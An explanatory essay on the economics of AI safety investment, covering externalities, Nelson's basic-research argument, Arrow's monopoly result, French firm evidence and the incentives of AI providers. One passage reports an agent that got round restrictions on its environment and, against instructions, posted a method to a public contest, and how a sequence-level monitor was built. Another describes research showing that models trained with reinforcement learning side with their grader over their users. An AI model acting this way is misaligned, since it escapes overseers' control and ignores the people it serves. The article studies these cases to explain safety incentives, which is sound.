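# Whether a Dominant AI Developer Captures Enough of the Benefits of Safety Work

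## What it means for a developer to capture the benefits of safety work

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems spend money on making them safe. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, pay researchers to find out why they misbehave, and sometimes hold back a launch. A profit-seeking firm will do this work only up to the point where its own gain covers the cost, but much of the benefit goes to businesses that use the model, to competitors, and to the wider public. Left to itself, a company will therefore probably do too little. A dominant developer, one with a large and lasting share of the market for the most capable models, may be an exception, because a firm that makes up more of the industry plausibly receives more of the benefit. Whether it receives enough depends on the kind of benefit and on what "enough" means.

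In late 2026, several developers lead the field and none has a monopoly. "Dominant" therefore describes a tendency of the industry, or a possibility, rather than any existing company.

### Externality, internalization and appropriability

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and does not enter that person's own accounts. Lynne Kiesling, on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, uses the common example of a front garden, whose keen owner spends thousands of dollars on trees and shrubs and hundreds more each year on flowers. The neighbours enjoy the garden without paying for it, so their enjoyment is a positive externality.

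Someone internalizes a benefit when they receive it themselves, so that it counts in their own decisions. A gardener's neighbours could make her internalize their enjoyment of her garden by paying her, and a town could do the same with a subsidy. She would also internalize it if she owned every house on the street and rented them out, because a prettier garden would raise the rents. She would still receive nothing from people who walk through from other parts of town and enjoy the garden.

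A developer can know about an effect on others without internalizing it. *Externalities, scarcity, and abundance* (Frischmann and Ramello, 2023) treats an effect as fully accounted for only when people decide as if they and those affected were one party. A developer does not internalize the harms its model could do to strangers just by publishing a list of them.

Suppose the gardener works out how to keep slugs off her beds without poison. Appropriability is how far the creator of knowledge can turn its value into profit, and here it is low because the neighbours can look over the fence and copy her. It rises if she can keep the method secret, sell it, or use it in many gardens of her own. The economist Richard Nelson's argument about who pays for basic research builds on this last point.

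Safety research produces knowledge about making AI systems safe that can be used on more than one model. Precaution is the testing, safeguards or delay that a developer applies to its own model or product. The two need separate treatment because other people benefit from them in different ways. They benefit from research by using it, and secrecy or a patent may let the developer charge for that use. Precaution benefits them by preventing harm, but a patent does not let the developer charge bystanders for preventing accidents.

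### Who gains when an accident does not happen

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots run on another company's language model. A chatbot might give a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. If the model's developer trains this fault away, the agencies benefit by avoiding a fine or a damaged reputation, and their travellers benefit too. The developer gains to the extent that the agencies pay more for access or remain customers longer. Rival developers may also gain, because a scandal about one chatbot can put buyers off all of them, although a rival might have preferred the scandal if it would have won the customers who left.

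Other accidents harm third parties, people who are not the firm's owners, employees or customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites intimate images made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm and may never have dealt with the developer.

A larger market share helps a developer capture some benefits of its safety work more than others. When the firm takes over its rivals' business, the benefits that went to them become its own. It captures customers' benefits only through what they pay or through their loyalty. It captures little of the benefit to third parties unless a court, a regulator or public anger makes it pay for harm.

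Tsoy's model shows how far even the customers' part can fall short. One company provides the language model, and several firms use it. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, adds safety training of its own if it wishes, and competes with the others for customers. Accidents cost the firms money and the provider nothing directly, so the provider earns a return on safety only because a safer model is worth more at the bargaining table. The bargain leaves part of that extra value with the firms, and as a result the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry's profit or for welfare in the market. The provider here is the only one in its market, about as dominant as a company can be, and it may still underinvest. (The model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. An extension that makes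 the provider liable for accidents gives a similar picture.)

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms using the model to spend more on safety than the joint-profit benchmark, which is what they would spend if they maximized their combined profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from other agencies, which benefits that agency but not the group as a whole. A single owner of all the agencies would have no rivals to take business from, and would lose that reason to spend on safety. A merger can therefore remove an incentive for safety as well as add one.

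### The claim and the objection

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) says that market concentration "may allow producers to better internalize any potential safety risks", including accidents and malicious use. Foundation models, which are large AI models that others can adapt to many uses, cost a great deal to train and little to run. The paper argues that this pushes the market for the best ones towards natural monopoly, where a single firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. It also lists the familiar drawbacks of concentration, such as high prices and concentrated economic power.

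One argument that a dominant developer would internalize more of the benefits of safety work is that competitive pressure might lead producers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research. This does not show that a larger firm captures more of the benefit of each piece of safety work, which is what "internalize" would ordinarily require. A company without rivals can take its time and still have no financial reason to spend that time protecting strangers, and a company in a desperate race might have a great deal of its own to lose from an accident. Both mechanisms could operate, but evidence that competition makes developers rush is not evidence that larger firms capture more of the benefit.

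*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: discounting of the future, a hazard externality, and a contest for the prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a disaster that permanently ends the profits of two competing firms. Each firm counts only its own lost profits. If the firms merged, their owner would count both firms' lost profits, but still not anyone else's losses.

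Vipra and Korinek had doubts from the start. They noted that firms with monopoly profits can afford to build more powerful models faster, and that those models may be more dangerous. Such firms also have more at stake in lobbying and could weaken their regulators. The doubts had grown by the following spring. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, write that concentration "may reduce incentives for safety precautions", while a monopoly in the hands of a responsible firm might allow more controlled progress. That benefit depends on the firm being responsible, which has little to do with its market share. The abstract of that version discusses how regulation can internalize safety concerns. By November, when Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised the paper again in *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4,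 the clear leader a year before. The safety passage in that version warns that competition may lead developers to cut corners, and it no longer credits concentration with better internalization. The claim that concentration improves internalization is therefore best read as a hypothesis, which Vipra and Korinek proposed in one sentence and then hedged.

The main objection to the idea that a dominant developer captures enough of the benefits of safety work is that the largest harms fall on people no firm is accountable to. Market share counts only buyers, and the person in a fake image or the town downwind of an accident has bought nothing. Bengio and colleagues add that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Courts might make developers answer for some of these harms, but it is unclear how well existing liability law suits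 AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for what a system does. On this view, even a monopolist would account only for the losses that would otherwise fall on rivals and would still ignore the other harms, which are most of what people worry about.

### How much is enough

A firm can do the right amount of safety work without receiving all the benefit, so the objection is not decisive. The firm's incentive to do more depends on what it gains from the next unit of work, and that gain can be adequate even if the firm misses out on most of the total benefit.

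The distinction between Pareto-relevant and irrelevant externalities goes back to Buchanan and Stubblebine's *Externality* (1962). In Knowledge Problem's version, a neighbour gives a gardener $20, which is what her flowers are worth to him. If she plants more because of the money, the externality was Pareto-relevant, meaning that a change in her behaviour could make someone better off and nobody worse off. If she keeps the money and plants no more, it was irrelevant. The neighbour still enjoys the flowers, but there is nothing to fix because she had already planted all the flowers worth planting.

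A developer's internalized share is the part of the total benefit from one more unit of safety work that reaches the developer itself. A developer captures *enough* if, when it stops, no further unit would be worth its cost to everyone combined. The invented figures below show that whether a developer captures enough depends only loosely on its share of the total benefit. Each round of testing costs $10 million. Each cell gives the benefit to everyone, including the developer, followed by the part that reaches the developer, in millions of dollars.

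| Testing round | Benefit drops suddenly | Benefit fades slowly | Last useful round protects strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 / 40 | 400 / 40 | 100 / 90 |
| 2 | 250 / 25 | 250 / 25 | 60 / 54 |
| 3 | 120 / 12 | 120 / 12 | 50 / 1 |
| 4 | 6 / 0.6 | 80 / 8 | 6 / 0 |
| Rounds the firm runs | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rounds worth running | 3 | 4 | 3 |

When the benefit drops suddenly, the firm receives only a tenth of it but still runs every round worth running. Its own gain covers the cost of each round through round three, and round four would cost more than its total benefit. When the benefit fades slowly, the firm receives the same tenth but skips a round worth eight times its cost. In the last column, the firm would collect about two thirds of the total available benefit, yet it stops before a round worth five times its cost. The early rounds in that case might catch faults that irritate paying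 customers, while round three might catch a rare failure that hurts someone else.

For the happy case in the table to hold with a share of one tenth, the benefit has to fall from more than ten times the cost to less than the cost in a single step. Some decisions fit this pattern. Knowledge Problem's *He Gets Vaccinated So He Can Get Kissed* gives the example of a man who gets a flu shot for his own sake. His friends and students also benefit, but paying him on their behalf might not change what he does. A developer that must fix a glaring flaw before anybody will buy its product is in much the same position.

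Most safety work probably has gradually diminishing returns, so a firm that receives only part of the benefit will do too little of it, though the shortfall may be smaller than the firm's share suggests. In Tsoy's model, the cost of accidents falls with a power of the amount of safety data. If doubling the data halves the avoidable accident cost, the gain from one more unit of data falls with the square of the amount. A firm that receives a constant tenth of the benefit then buys √0.1, or about 32%, of the data worth buying. Avoidable accident costs end up roughly three times as high as they should be, compared with ten times if the firm bought only a tenth of that data.

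An externality can also be irrelevant because everyone else stops valuing more of the good before the firm does. In *Irrelevant Internalities, Irrelevant Externalities, and Irrelevant Anxieties*, Haddock (2003) imagines a rancher who owns an island and enjoys her woods, so she keeps more forest than timber and cattle prices alone would justify. Passing sailors like the view, but they see less of the island than she does, and less often, so they may have all the forest they care about long before she stops planting. If so, the number of sailors doesn't matter. The argument fails if some sailor would still value another acre when she stops. The island then has too little forest, even if the rancher cares more than any sailor.

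A dominant developer might have a large enough stake in safety to do all the safety work worth doing, even though other developers would benefit without contributing. This seems reasonable for faults that mainly embarrass the company or drive away its customers. It is much harder to believe for accidents that injure or kill outsiders, because they can still benefit from extra protection after it stops being worthwhile for the company.

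## Why broad firms pay for basic research

When a firm pays for safety research, other firms can often use the resulting knowledge without paying. Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the general problem in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Basic research, like much safety research, aims at understanding rather than a particular product. Nelson argued that some companies fund it because they make so many different things that they can expect to use whatever they learn.

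### The argument from breadth

Basic research is harder to plan than product development. An engineer improving a pump knows what would count as success, whereas a scientist doing basic research changes the goal as results come in. Nelson thought this was sensible, because a scientist who held to the original goal would get less for the money. His example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak strain of cholera. The birds fell ill and recovered. Pasteur later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, and when they stayed healthy, he changed his research to find out why.

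The results are also hard to sell. Much of their value lies in further research, often by people in other fields, and Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who used the metal for that reason would owe the discoverer something, as would an inventor who went on to test related metals and anyone who profited from that inventor's findings. A patent system that enforced all these debts would be impossibly complicated. Private sales are difficult too, because buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

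A firm that cannot sell a research result can gain from it only by using it. Its gain therefore depends on its technological breadth, the range of products and fields in which it can use the result. A company with one product benefits only if the discovery happens to bear on that product, so a company with "fingers in many pies", as Nelson put it, is much more likely to benefit. Because the broader company expects to capture more of the value of each project, it will pay for projects that a narrow firm would turn down.

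Nelson's example was Du Pont, the American chemical company. According to the magazine Distillations, its executive committee approved $25,000 a month for "pure" research and the hiring of 25 chemists in March 1927. One of them was Wallace Carothers, who studied very long molecules. Nelson called Carothers's work "an unrestricted foray into the unknown", but Du Pont still had a commercial reason to pay for it, because it believed that almost any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry would be worth something to the company.

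Carothers's work led to nylon. According to Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance*, nylon reached mass production in 1939 after five years and $27 million of applied research. The pure research programme cost $25,000 a month, so it would have taken 90 years to spend that much. A smaller company could perhaps have afforded Carothers, but it would have struggled to develop what he found.

*The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) examines a second case, Bell Telephone Laboratories, which belonged to the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its manufacturing subsidiary. In 1946 Bell began a research programme on semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity less well than metals do. The early project reports gave its purpose as advancing knowledge about semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers. By the summer of 1948 the researchers had invented the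 transistor, a small and efficient amplifier.

Bell let its scientists choose their own projects, expecting that good science in the right fields would be useful somewhere in the telephone system. Managers controlled the choice of fields mainly through hiring. Bell employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, because a communications company was unlikely to use their discoveries. So even a very broad firm has reason to fund basic research only in fields where it has many uses for the results.

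Bell was a broad firm, but the transistor had far more uses than Bell's own business covered. Nelson thought the device mattered most in products that had been uneconomical without it, such as compact computers and airborne navigation systems. Much of the benefit from those products went to other manufacturers and their customers.

### Breadth, size and monopoly

Nelson tied basic research to a firm's breadth, not to its size or market dominance. A company that makes only cement may have no use for a discovery about dyes, even if it employs 100,000 people and controls the entire cement market. A company with a tenth of the market in each of thirty industries could use far more of what its scientists found.

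Nelson did think monopoly helped in some ways. In a competitive market, a firm whose discovery does not quickly lead to a patent has to keep it secret, and it loses its advantage if a rival finds out. A monopolist can hold on to the knowledge until it becomes useful. Basic research also takes a long time to produce a return and often fails, which is a bigger problem for a firm worried about surviving the next few years. Nelson concluded that a country that wants business to do more of its basic research must accept large, diversified firms with near-monopolies in several markets. AT&T was roughly such a firm. It dominated American telephone service and also drew on a wide range of technologies, so the Bell case cannot show whether dominance or breadth mattered more.

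Arrow's paper contains the best-known argument on the other side. He showed that an invention is always worth less to a monopolist than to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry.

An invented example shows why. Buyers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging $80, selling 20 units and earning $400. Competing firms would push the price down to $60 and sell 40 units.

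Now someone finds a way to cut the cost to $50. The monopolist lowers the price to $75, sells 25 units and earns $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it. An inventor who licenses it to the competing firms can charge them the full $10 saving on each of their 40 units, or $400 in total. The monopolist gains less because it sells fewer units on which to make the saving.

If a much larger invention cuts the cost to $10, the licensing inventor can collect the whole monopoly profit of $2,025. The monopolist would also earn $2,025 but was already making $400, so the invention adds only $1,625.

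| | Cost falls from $60 to $50 | Cost falls from $60 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's gain | $225 | $1,625 |
| Licensing inventor's gain if every user pays | $400 | $2,025 |
| Share of royalties the inventor must collect to match the monopolist | 56% | 80% |

The last row is included because Arrow's comparison assumed that the inventor could collect a royalty from every user, which set aside the problem Nelson started from. Arrow saw only one reason why monopoly might give the stronger incentive, which was that a monopolist might be better at turning knowledge into profit. Even then, this advantage would have to outweigh the weaker incentive that came from already having profits. In the example, the smaller invention is worth more to the monopolist than to the inventor once copying costs the inventor more than 44% of the royalties, and the larger one once copying costs more than 20%.

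Basic research probably leaks more than that, and Arrow thought it especially unlikely to be rewarded. His result therefore weakens Nelson's argument less than it first seems to. It applies more strongly when a monopolist is deciding whether to improve a product that already earns a good profit, and when an outsider could have patented and licensed the improvement. It applies less strongly to a company that is merely ahead, as the leading AI developers are. Arrow's monopolist is a firm protected by barriers to entry. He considered a temporary leader, whom newcomers with their own inventions could displace, closer to the competitive case.

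### Evidence from French firms

Economists call Nelson's claim the diversification hypothesis, a name that Link and Long (1981) used in the title of an early test. It is hard to test because broad firms are usually also large, and size may have its own advantages. For example, a firm that cannot license a cost saving can still apply it to everything it makes, so the saving is worth more to a firm that makes more.

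*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) tried to separate the two using French data from 2000 to 2006, with 13,708 observations that each covered one firm in one year. A government survey recorded what the firms spent on basic and on applied research, and ownership records showed which broad industries each firm was in, directly or through affiliated companies. The paper tested whether firms in more industries spent more on basic research relative to applied research, holding the number of employees constant.

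Each additional industry a firm operated in was associated with a rise of about three percentage points in its ratio of basic to applied research spending, which is half the average ratio for a firm in a single industry. The relationship weakened slightly but persisted when Akcigit and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and controlled for their research areas and earlier patents. The number of employees made no detectable difference in those comparisons. Nelson's argument predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if size is what matters.

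The causation could still run the other way, since a firm that is good at basic research might expand into new industries to use its discoveries. To address this, Akcigit and colleagues looked at firms that had become broad because of French politics. After François Mitterrand became president in 1981, the government nationalized companies across many industries. The French state often merged unrelated businesses into large conglomerates, and firms with a state shareholding in the mid-1980s were still in about 1.5 more industries than other firms two decades later. When Akcigit and colleagues used only the differences in breadth associated with this history, the estimated effect of breadth was about three times as large.

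That makes the case for causation stronger, but not conclusive. State ownership might have left firms with research laboratories as well as extra subsidiaries, and laboratories can last longer than the policy that created them. Akcigit and colleagues allowed for current state ownership, public research subsidies and links with universities, which addresses the most obvious forms of this problem. Another weakness is that the survey relies on firms to separate basic from applied research, and the line between them is blurred.

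The regressions compare breadth with employment and leave out market share, so they do not directly test whether dominance matters. The economic model that Akcigit and colleagues built on the data gives a clearer idea of how the two differ. In the model, a basic discovery has one application in the industry the firm was aiming at and a random number of others scattered across the economy. The firm can use those other applications only in industries where it already operates. If the economy has *M* industries, the firm is in *m* of them, and a discovery has *p* further applications on average, the firm can expect to use

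*p* × *m*/*M*.

A firm in three of ten industries can use 30% of the further applications, and a firm in one can use 10%, whether it sells one of that industry's products or nearly all of them. The model uses Nelson's assumption that market share does not affect this percentage, so a firm in the model could take over its whole industry without capturing any more of the benefit that falls in other industries.

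After fitting their model to French data, Akcigit and colleagues estimated that firms do not capture 68% of the spillovers from their basic research to other industries. This figure is for the French economy as a whole, and an unusually broad firm would capture more. The estimate also leaves out what other firms in the same industry gain by building on a discovery.

A low share does not necessarily mean too little research, so Akcigit and colleagues estimated the harm to welfare separately. They found that misallocated research reduces welfare by the equivalent of 4.6 percentage points of consumption. Firms in the model do too little basic research and slightly too much applied research, partly because they use applied research to take product lines from one another. (Tsoy's travel agencies overspend on safety for much the same reason.) A flat subsidy for all research would therefore add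 to the excess applied research. The best policy in the model pays 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research.

Nelson had reached a similar conclusion in 1959 without any data. He assumed that a government laboratory could do the same basic research as a private one at no greater cost. A private laboratory expands until its last project only just pays for itself. Since other people also benefit from that project, it is worth more to society than it costs, and one more is probably worth doing too. That companies do some basic research is therefore evidence that the country should do more. Nelson admitted that the argument was not conclusive, because one piece of basic research is not interchangeable with another.

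### Capturing knowledge and spreading it

A broad firm can gain from a discovery without keeping it from others. Du Pont could have made nylon even if every other company had read Carothers's papers, though it would have earned less. The other ways of capturing more of the benefit, such as secrecy and patents, work by stopping others from using the knowledge.

Arrow thought this conflict was unavoidable in a market economy. Once a discovery exists, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so the best price is zero, but at that price nobody can earn a return on research. A firm that charges for its discovery or keeps it secret will be paid for its work, but some people who could have used the discovery will go without. The loss is larger for basic research because its main users are other researchers, and keeping them out slows the next round of discoveries.

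A rise in a firm's share of the benefit is therefore not always good. Suppose a result would be worth $100 million if everyone could use it, and the firm would receive $10 million of that. If the firm keeps the result secret, it is worth only $30 million, but the firm receives $20 million. The firm's share rises from a tenth to two thirds, and it has twice as much reason to do such research, but everyone else's benefit falls from $90 million to $10 million. Secrecy might still be worthwhile if the research would not happen otherwise, but we cannot infer that from the larger share alone.

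Openness can also benefit the firm. European scientists built on Carothers's findings to develop other synthetic fibres, and Time reports that Du Pont later had to buy manufacturing rights from European companies when it wanted to make Dacron and similar materials. Du Pont lost some of the value of Carothers's work this way, but it gained access to fibres its own chemists had not developed. Nelson found that Bell's scientists published as much and as well as those at the best universities, and that the freedom to publish attracted people who would not have worked for any other company, even though Bell's salaries were not especially high.

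The economist Nathan Rosenberg collected other reasons for basic research that have little to do with breadth. As AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarizes them, a firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and basic research can show a government buyer that the firm is competent. A narrow firm could have either motive, so breadth explains only part of why companies do this work.

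Almost half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still agreed with most of what he had written, but he had been wrong about patents. American courts had allowed patents on a good deal of science, including isolated genes and purified proteins. He also no longer believed that basic researchers pay little attention to practical uses. His study of the transistor had changed his mind, and he thought it should have warned him that people would try to patent the results.

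Nelson now had examples of the harm that patents on science could do. An oncologist at Johns Hopkins University found an antibody that recognizes stem cells, and the resulting patent also claimed other antibodies that do the same job. One company obtained an exclusive licence. Another company, the first to develop a workable method of isolating the cells, lost a lawsuit over the patent and in effect closed down. Nelson thought science advances fastest when many people with competing ideas can work from the same results, because nobody can see in advance which approach will succeed. He wanted fewer and narrower patents on science. He accepted that companies would almost certainly do less basic research as a result, and suggested that universities could do more.

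Nelson described his explanation of why some big firms do basic research as a prelude to his main argument, that government should carry most of the cost. This matters for anyone who uses his argument to defend dominant firms. A broad firm will pay for research that narrow firms would not, but if it keeps the results to itself, nobody else can try the approaches it overlooks.

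## What an AI developer gains from its own safety research

Safety research can make a developer's model more appealing to customers, or it can produce mathematical results that apply equally to rivals' models. The table ranks five kinds of safety research, from the one whose benefits a developer can keep most easily to the one whose benefits it can hardly keep at all. The ranking is a judgement based on a few recent examples.

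| Kind of research | What the developer gets | What rivals can copy | What raises the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that also makes the model more useful | A better product | The idea, but not the data | More uses and more users |
| Monitoring of deployed agents | Agents safe enough to release | The general design | More sessions to learn from |
| Interpretability | Cheaper safeguards | The recipe, but not the finished tool | More requests to check |
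| Tests for dangerous abilities | A warning before release | Most of it, once published | More to lose from an accident |
| Theory of how models acquire goals | Better decisions about future training | All of it, once published | More models to train |

### Research that improves the product

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour learned in one setting would carry over to others. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the scores its answers receive, and mixed in a small number of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model beat a comparison model, trained with the same amount of computing, on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered medical advice and mental-health support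 as well as deception and cheating. OpenAI can expect to earn a return on this work because it has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom value better medical advice.

Training on health conversations alone also improved the model's behaviour in other fields. Du Pont had to own many businesses to use whatever its chemists found, but an AI developer can apply a result like this everywhere its one model is used. A much smaller developer with a general-purpose model could do the same.

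OpenAI published the idea but not the data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with their own data. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. If so, a rival needs more than the published idea to reproduce the result. It could hire the people who made OpenAI's data, since researchers who change jobs bring know-how that papers leave out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes developers competing for leading researchers with growing pay packages.

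Monitoring can benefit the developer even more directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own. During limited internal use, the agent got round restrictions on its working environment, and OpenAI suspended access. Many existing safeguards judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together did something nobody would have approved. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. A developer earns nothing from an agent it has to keep switched off, so it captures much of the value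 of making the agent safe to use.

More users should make this research more productive. A failure that happens once in a million sessions would turn up about ten times a month at a developer with ten million sessions a month, and about once every ten months at one with 100,000. But OpenAI found its failures without outside customers, so a large user base is not always necessary.

The same episode shows how quickly ideas can spread. The agent had found a faster way to train a small language model and, against its instructions, posted the method to a public contest. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of them came from a model made by Anthropic, a competitor. The method was unrelated to safety, but a simple safety technique could presumably spread just as fast.

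### Research that makes safeguards cheaper

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can check every request, but this may double the cost of running the service. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead trained probes, which are small classifiers that recognize harmful requests from the numbers the main model computes as it reads them. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe costs very little to run. The best probes did about as well as a language-model checker at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also used a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the rest, which worked better than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since put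 probes into Gemini, its main model.

The savings grow with the number of requests a developer handles, while the cost of the research stays the same. Suppose that checking everything with a language model would cost a large developer $1 billion a year and a small one $50 million. Cutting that cost to a fiftieth would save the large developer $980 million and the small one $49 million, provided they would otherwise have paid for the checks. This advantage comes from size, and size had no detectable effect on the French firms' mix of basic and applied research.

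Kramár and colleagues wrote their paper as a case study for other developers, and their work built on designs that Cunningham and colleagues published in 2025. A rival cannot copy the finished probe, because it works only on the internal states of one model, but it can use the same method to train its own. Google keeps all the savings on its own computing bill. Potential victims of cyberattacks benefit only to the extent that the probes stop attackers, and the probes do little against people who keep adapting their requests.

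### Tests and theory

A test for dangerous abilities might measure whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. The most valuable result may be one that gives the developer a reason not to release the model. Many of the people protected by that decision will not be the developer's customers, and making more products or serving more industries does little to change that. The developer gains mainly by avoiding an accident that would have hurt it too.

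OpenAI also built tests for its long-running agent, though these were for detecting unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous abilities. It based them on incidents that its existing tests had missed, and found that improving the agent's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It described the incidents publicly, expecting other developers to face the same problems. A competitor can use those descriptions to write similar tests without having had the incidents itself.

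Theory of how models acquire goals is the closest of the five to the basic research Nelson had in mind. One worry is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever grades it, even when its users want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, describe a way to detect this. They trained versions of a model on invented documents that taught it that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Versions from later in the original training sided more with the grader.

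Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies compete, so their willingness to let staff publish together suggests that neither expected to gain much by keeping the theory private. An earlier mathematical model of the same problem, *Physics of RL*, appeared free on an internet forum. A developer might use such work to avoid an expensive training mistake, but so can any rival who reads it.

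### Publishing a result or keeping it secret

A developer can capture more of the benefit of its research by not publishing it. DeepMind long published its research openly but now delays or withholds some of it. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that certain papers face a six-month embargo and need several approvals before publication. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed poorly or exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If any of those weaknesses concerned safety, the people using the models had a strong interest in knowing about them. DeepMind still published the detailed paper on probes the following January.

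Dominance reduces the direct harm from keeping a safety method secret, because less of the market goes without it. Suppose a method prevents a certain kind of accident in any model that uses it. If a developer with 20% of the market keeps the method to itself, the other 80% goes without, compared with only 20% if the developer has 80% of the market. A smaller developer may also be more tempted to keep the method secret, because it has more customers to win.

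Dominance does not make up for losing other researchers' contributions. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the reward-seeking test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. OpenAI and Apollo thus learned, without doing the work themselves, that their result may not hold for every model. *Position* (2025) proposes encouraging more such work by requiring leading developers to release a small open model alongside each major one. Outsiders could develop safety methods on the small model, and the developer could apply them to the large one.

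There are options between full publication and secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares AI developers with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on harmful side effects but not how they make the drug. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers whether outside evaluators who inspect a developer should publish their main findings, only the fact that a review took place, or nothing. Developers may be more willing to take part if evaluators publish less, but if evaluators publish nothing, developers face no public pressure to fix serious problems.

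The case for publishing also depends on what the research is about. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models laboratories racing to build more capable systems. If they all published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. Better safety research can instead lead them to race faster, which offsets part of the safety gain. When safety research becomes 25% more productive at every laboratory, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% if none of them speeds up, but only to 66% once they respond by racing faster. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

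### How access fees pay for safety

A developer that keeps its safety results private still has to get customers to pay for their value. In Tsoy's model, a language-model provider serves competing firms and buys its safety data before negotiating an access fee with each firm.

The provider can charge more for a safer model because the model leaves each firm with lower accident costs and less safety training to do. With a subscription, the fee is

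running cost + *φ* × (the firm's gain from having the model),

where *φ* is the provider's bargaining power, between zero and one. If *φ* is one half, the provider pays the full cost of another batch of data and receives half of what it is worth to the firms. The firms would gain by clubbing together to pay for more, but each negotiates alone.

The shortfall can be large. The provider's data is less relevant to a particular firm than the firm's own. Suppose 100 of the provider's examples are as useful as 10 of the firm's, and 10,000 are as useful as 100. If the firms also do some safety training themselves, a provider with *φ* of one half buys only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but the safety costs more than it should. If the firms rely entirely on the provider, a shortfall makes their products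 less safe.

Competing firms tend to err in the other direction, because each counts the sales it takes from the others as a gain. In Tsoy's formulas, with five firms selling moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), a cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. If doubling the data halves avoidable accident costs, each firm wants about 50% more data than would maximize joint profit. But customers also gain from lower costs, and when their gains as buyers are included, the same firms spend slightly too little.

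The provider's return grows with the number of firms it serves, because one round of training helps them all. Tsoy suggests that competition among providers would lower fees without changing investment, but this seems to assume that each provider keeps as many customers as before. Under the same formula, a provider in the example above that lost half its customers would buy a quarter as much data. The model therefore somewhat supports the idea that a dominant developer has more reason to invest in safety. However, it leaves out catastrophic risk, and the fee reflects only what safety is worth to the firms, which may be very little when the people harmed are strangers to them.

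*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its product. The two agree how to split the revenue before either invests. The developer then makes the product safer, and the specialist improves its safety further. Each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only part of the revenue that work brings in.

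In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which two companies split evenly, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of about 0.19. If each added 0.5, both would make 0.25, but neither can trust the other to do it. A rule requiring both to add 0.5 therefore makes both better off.

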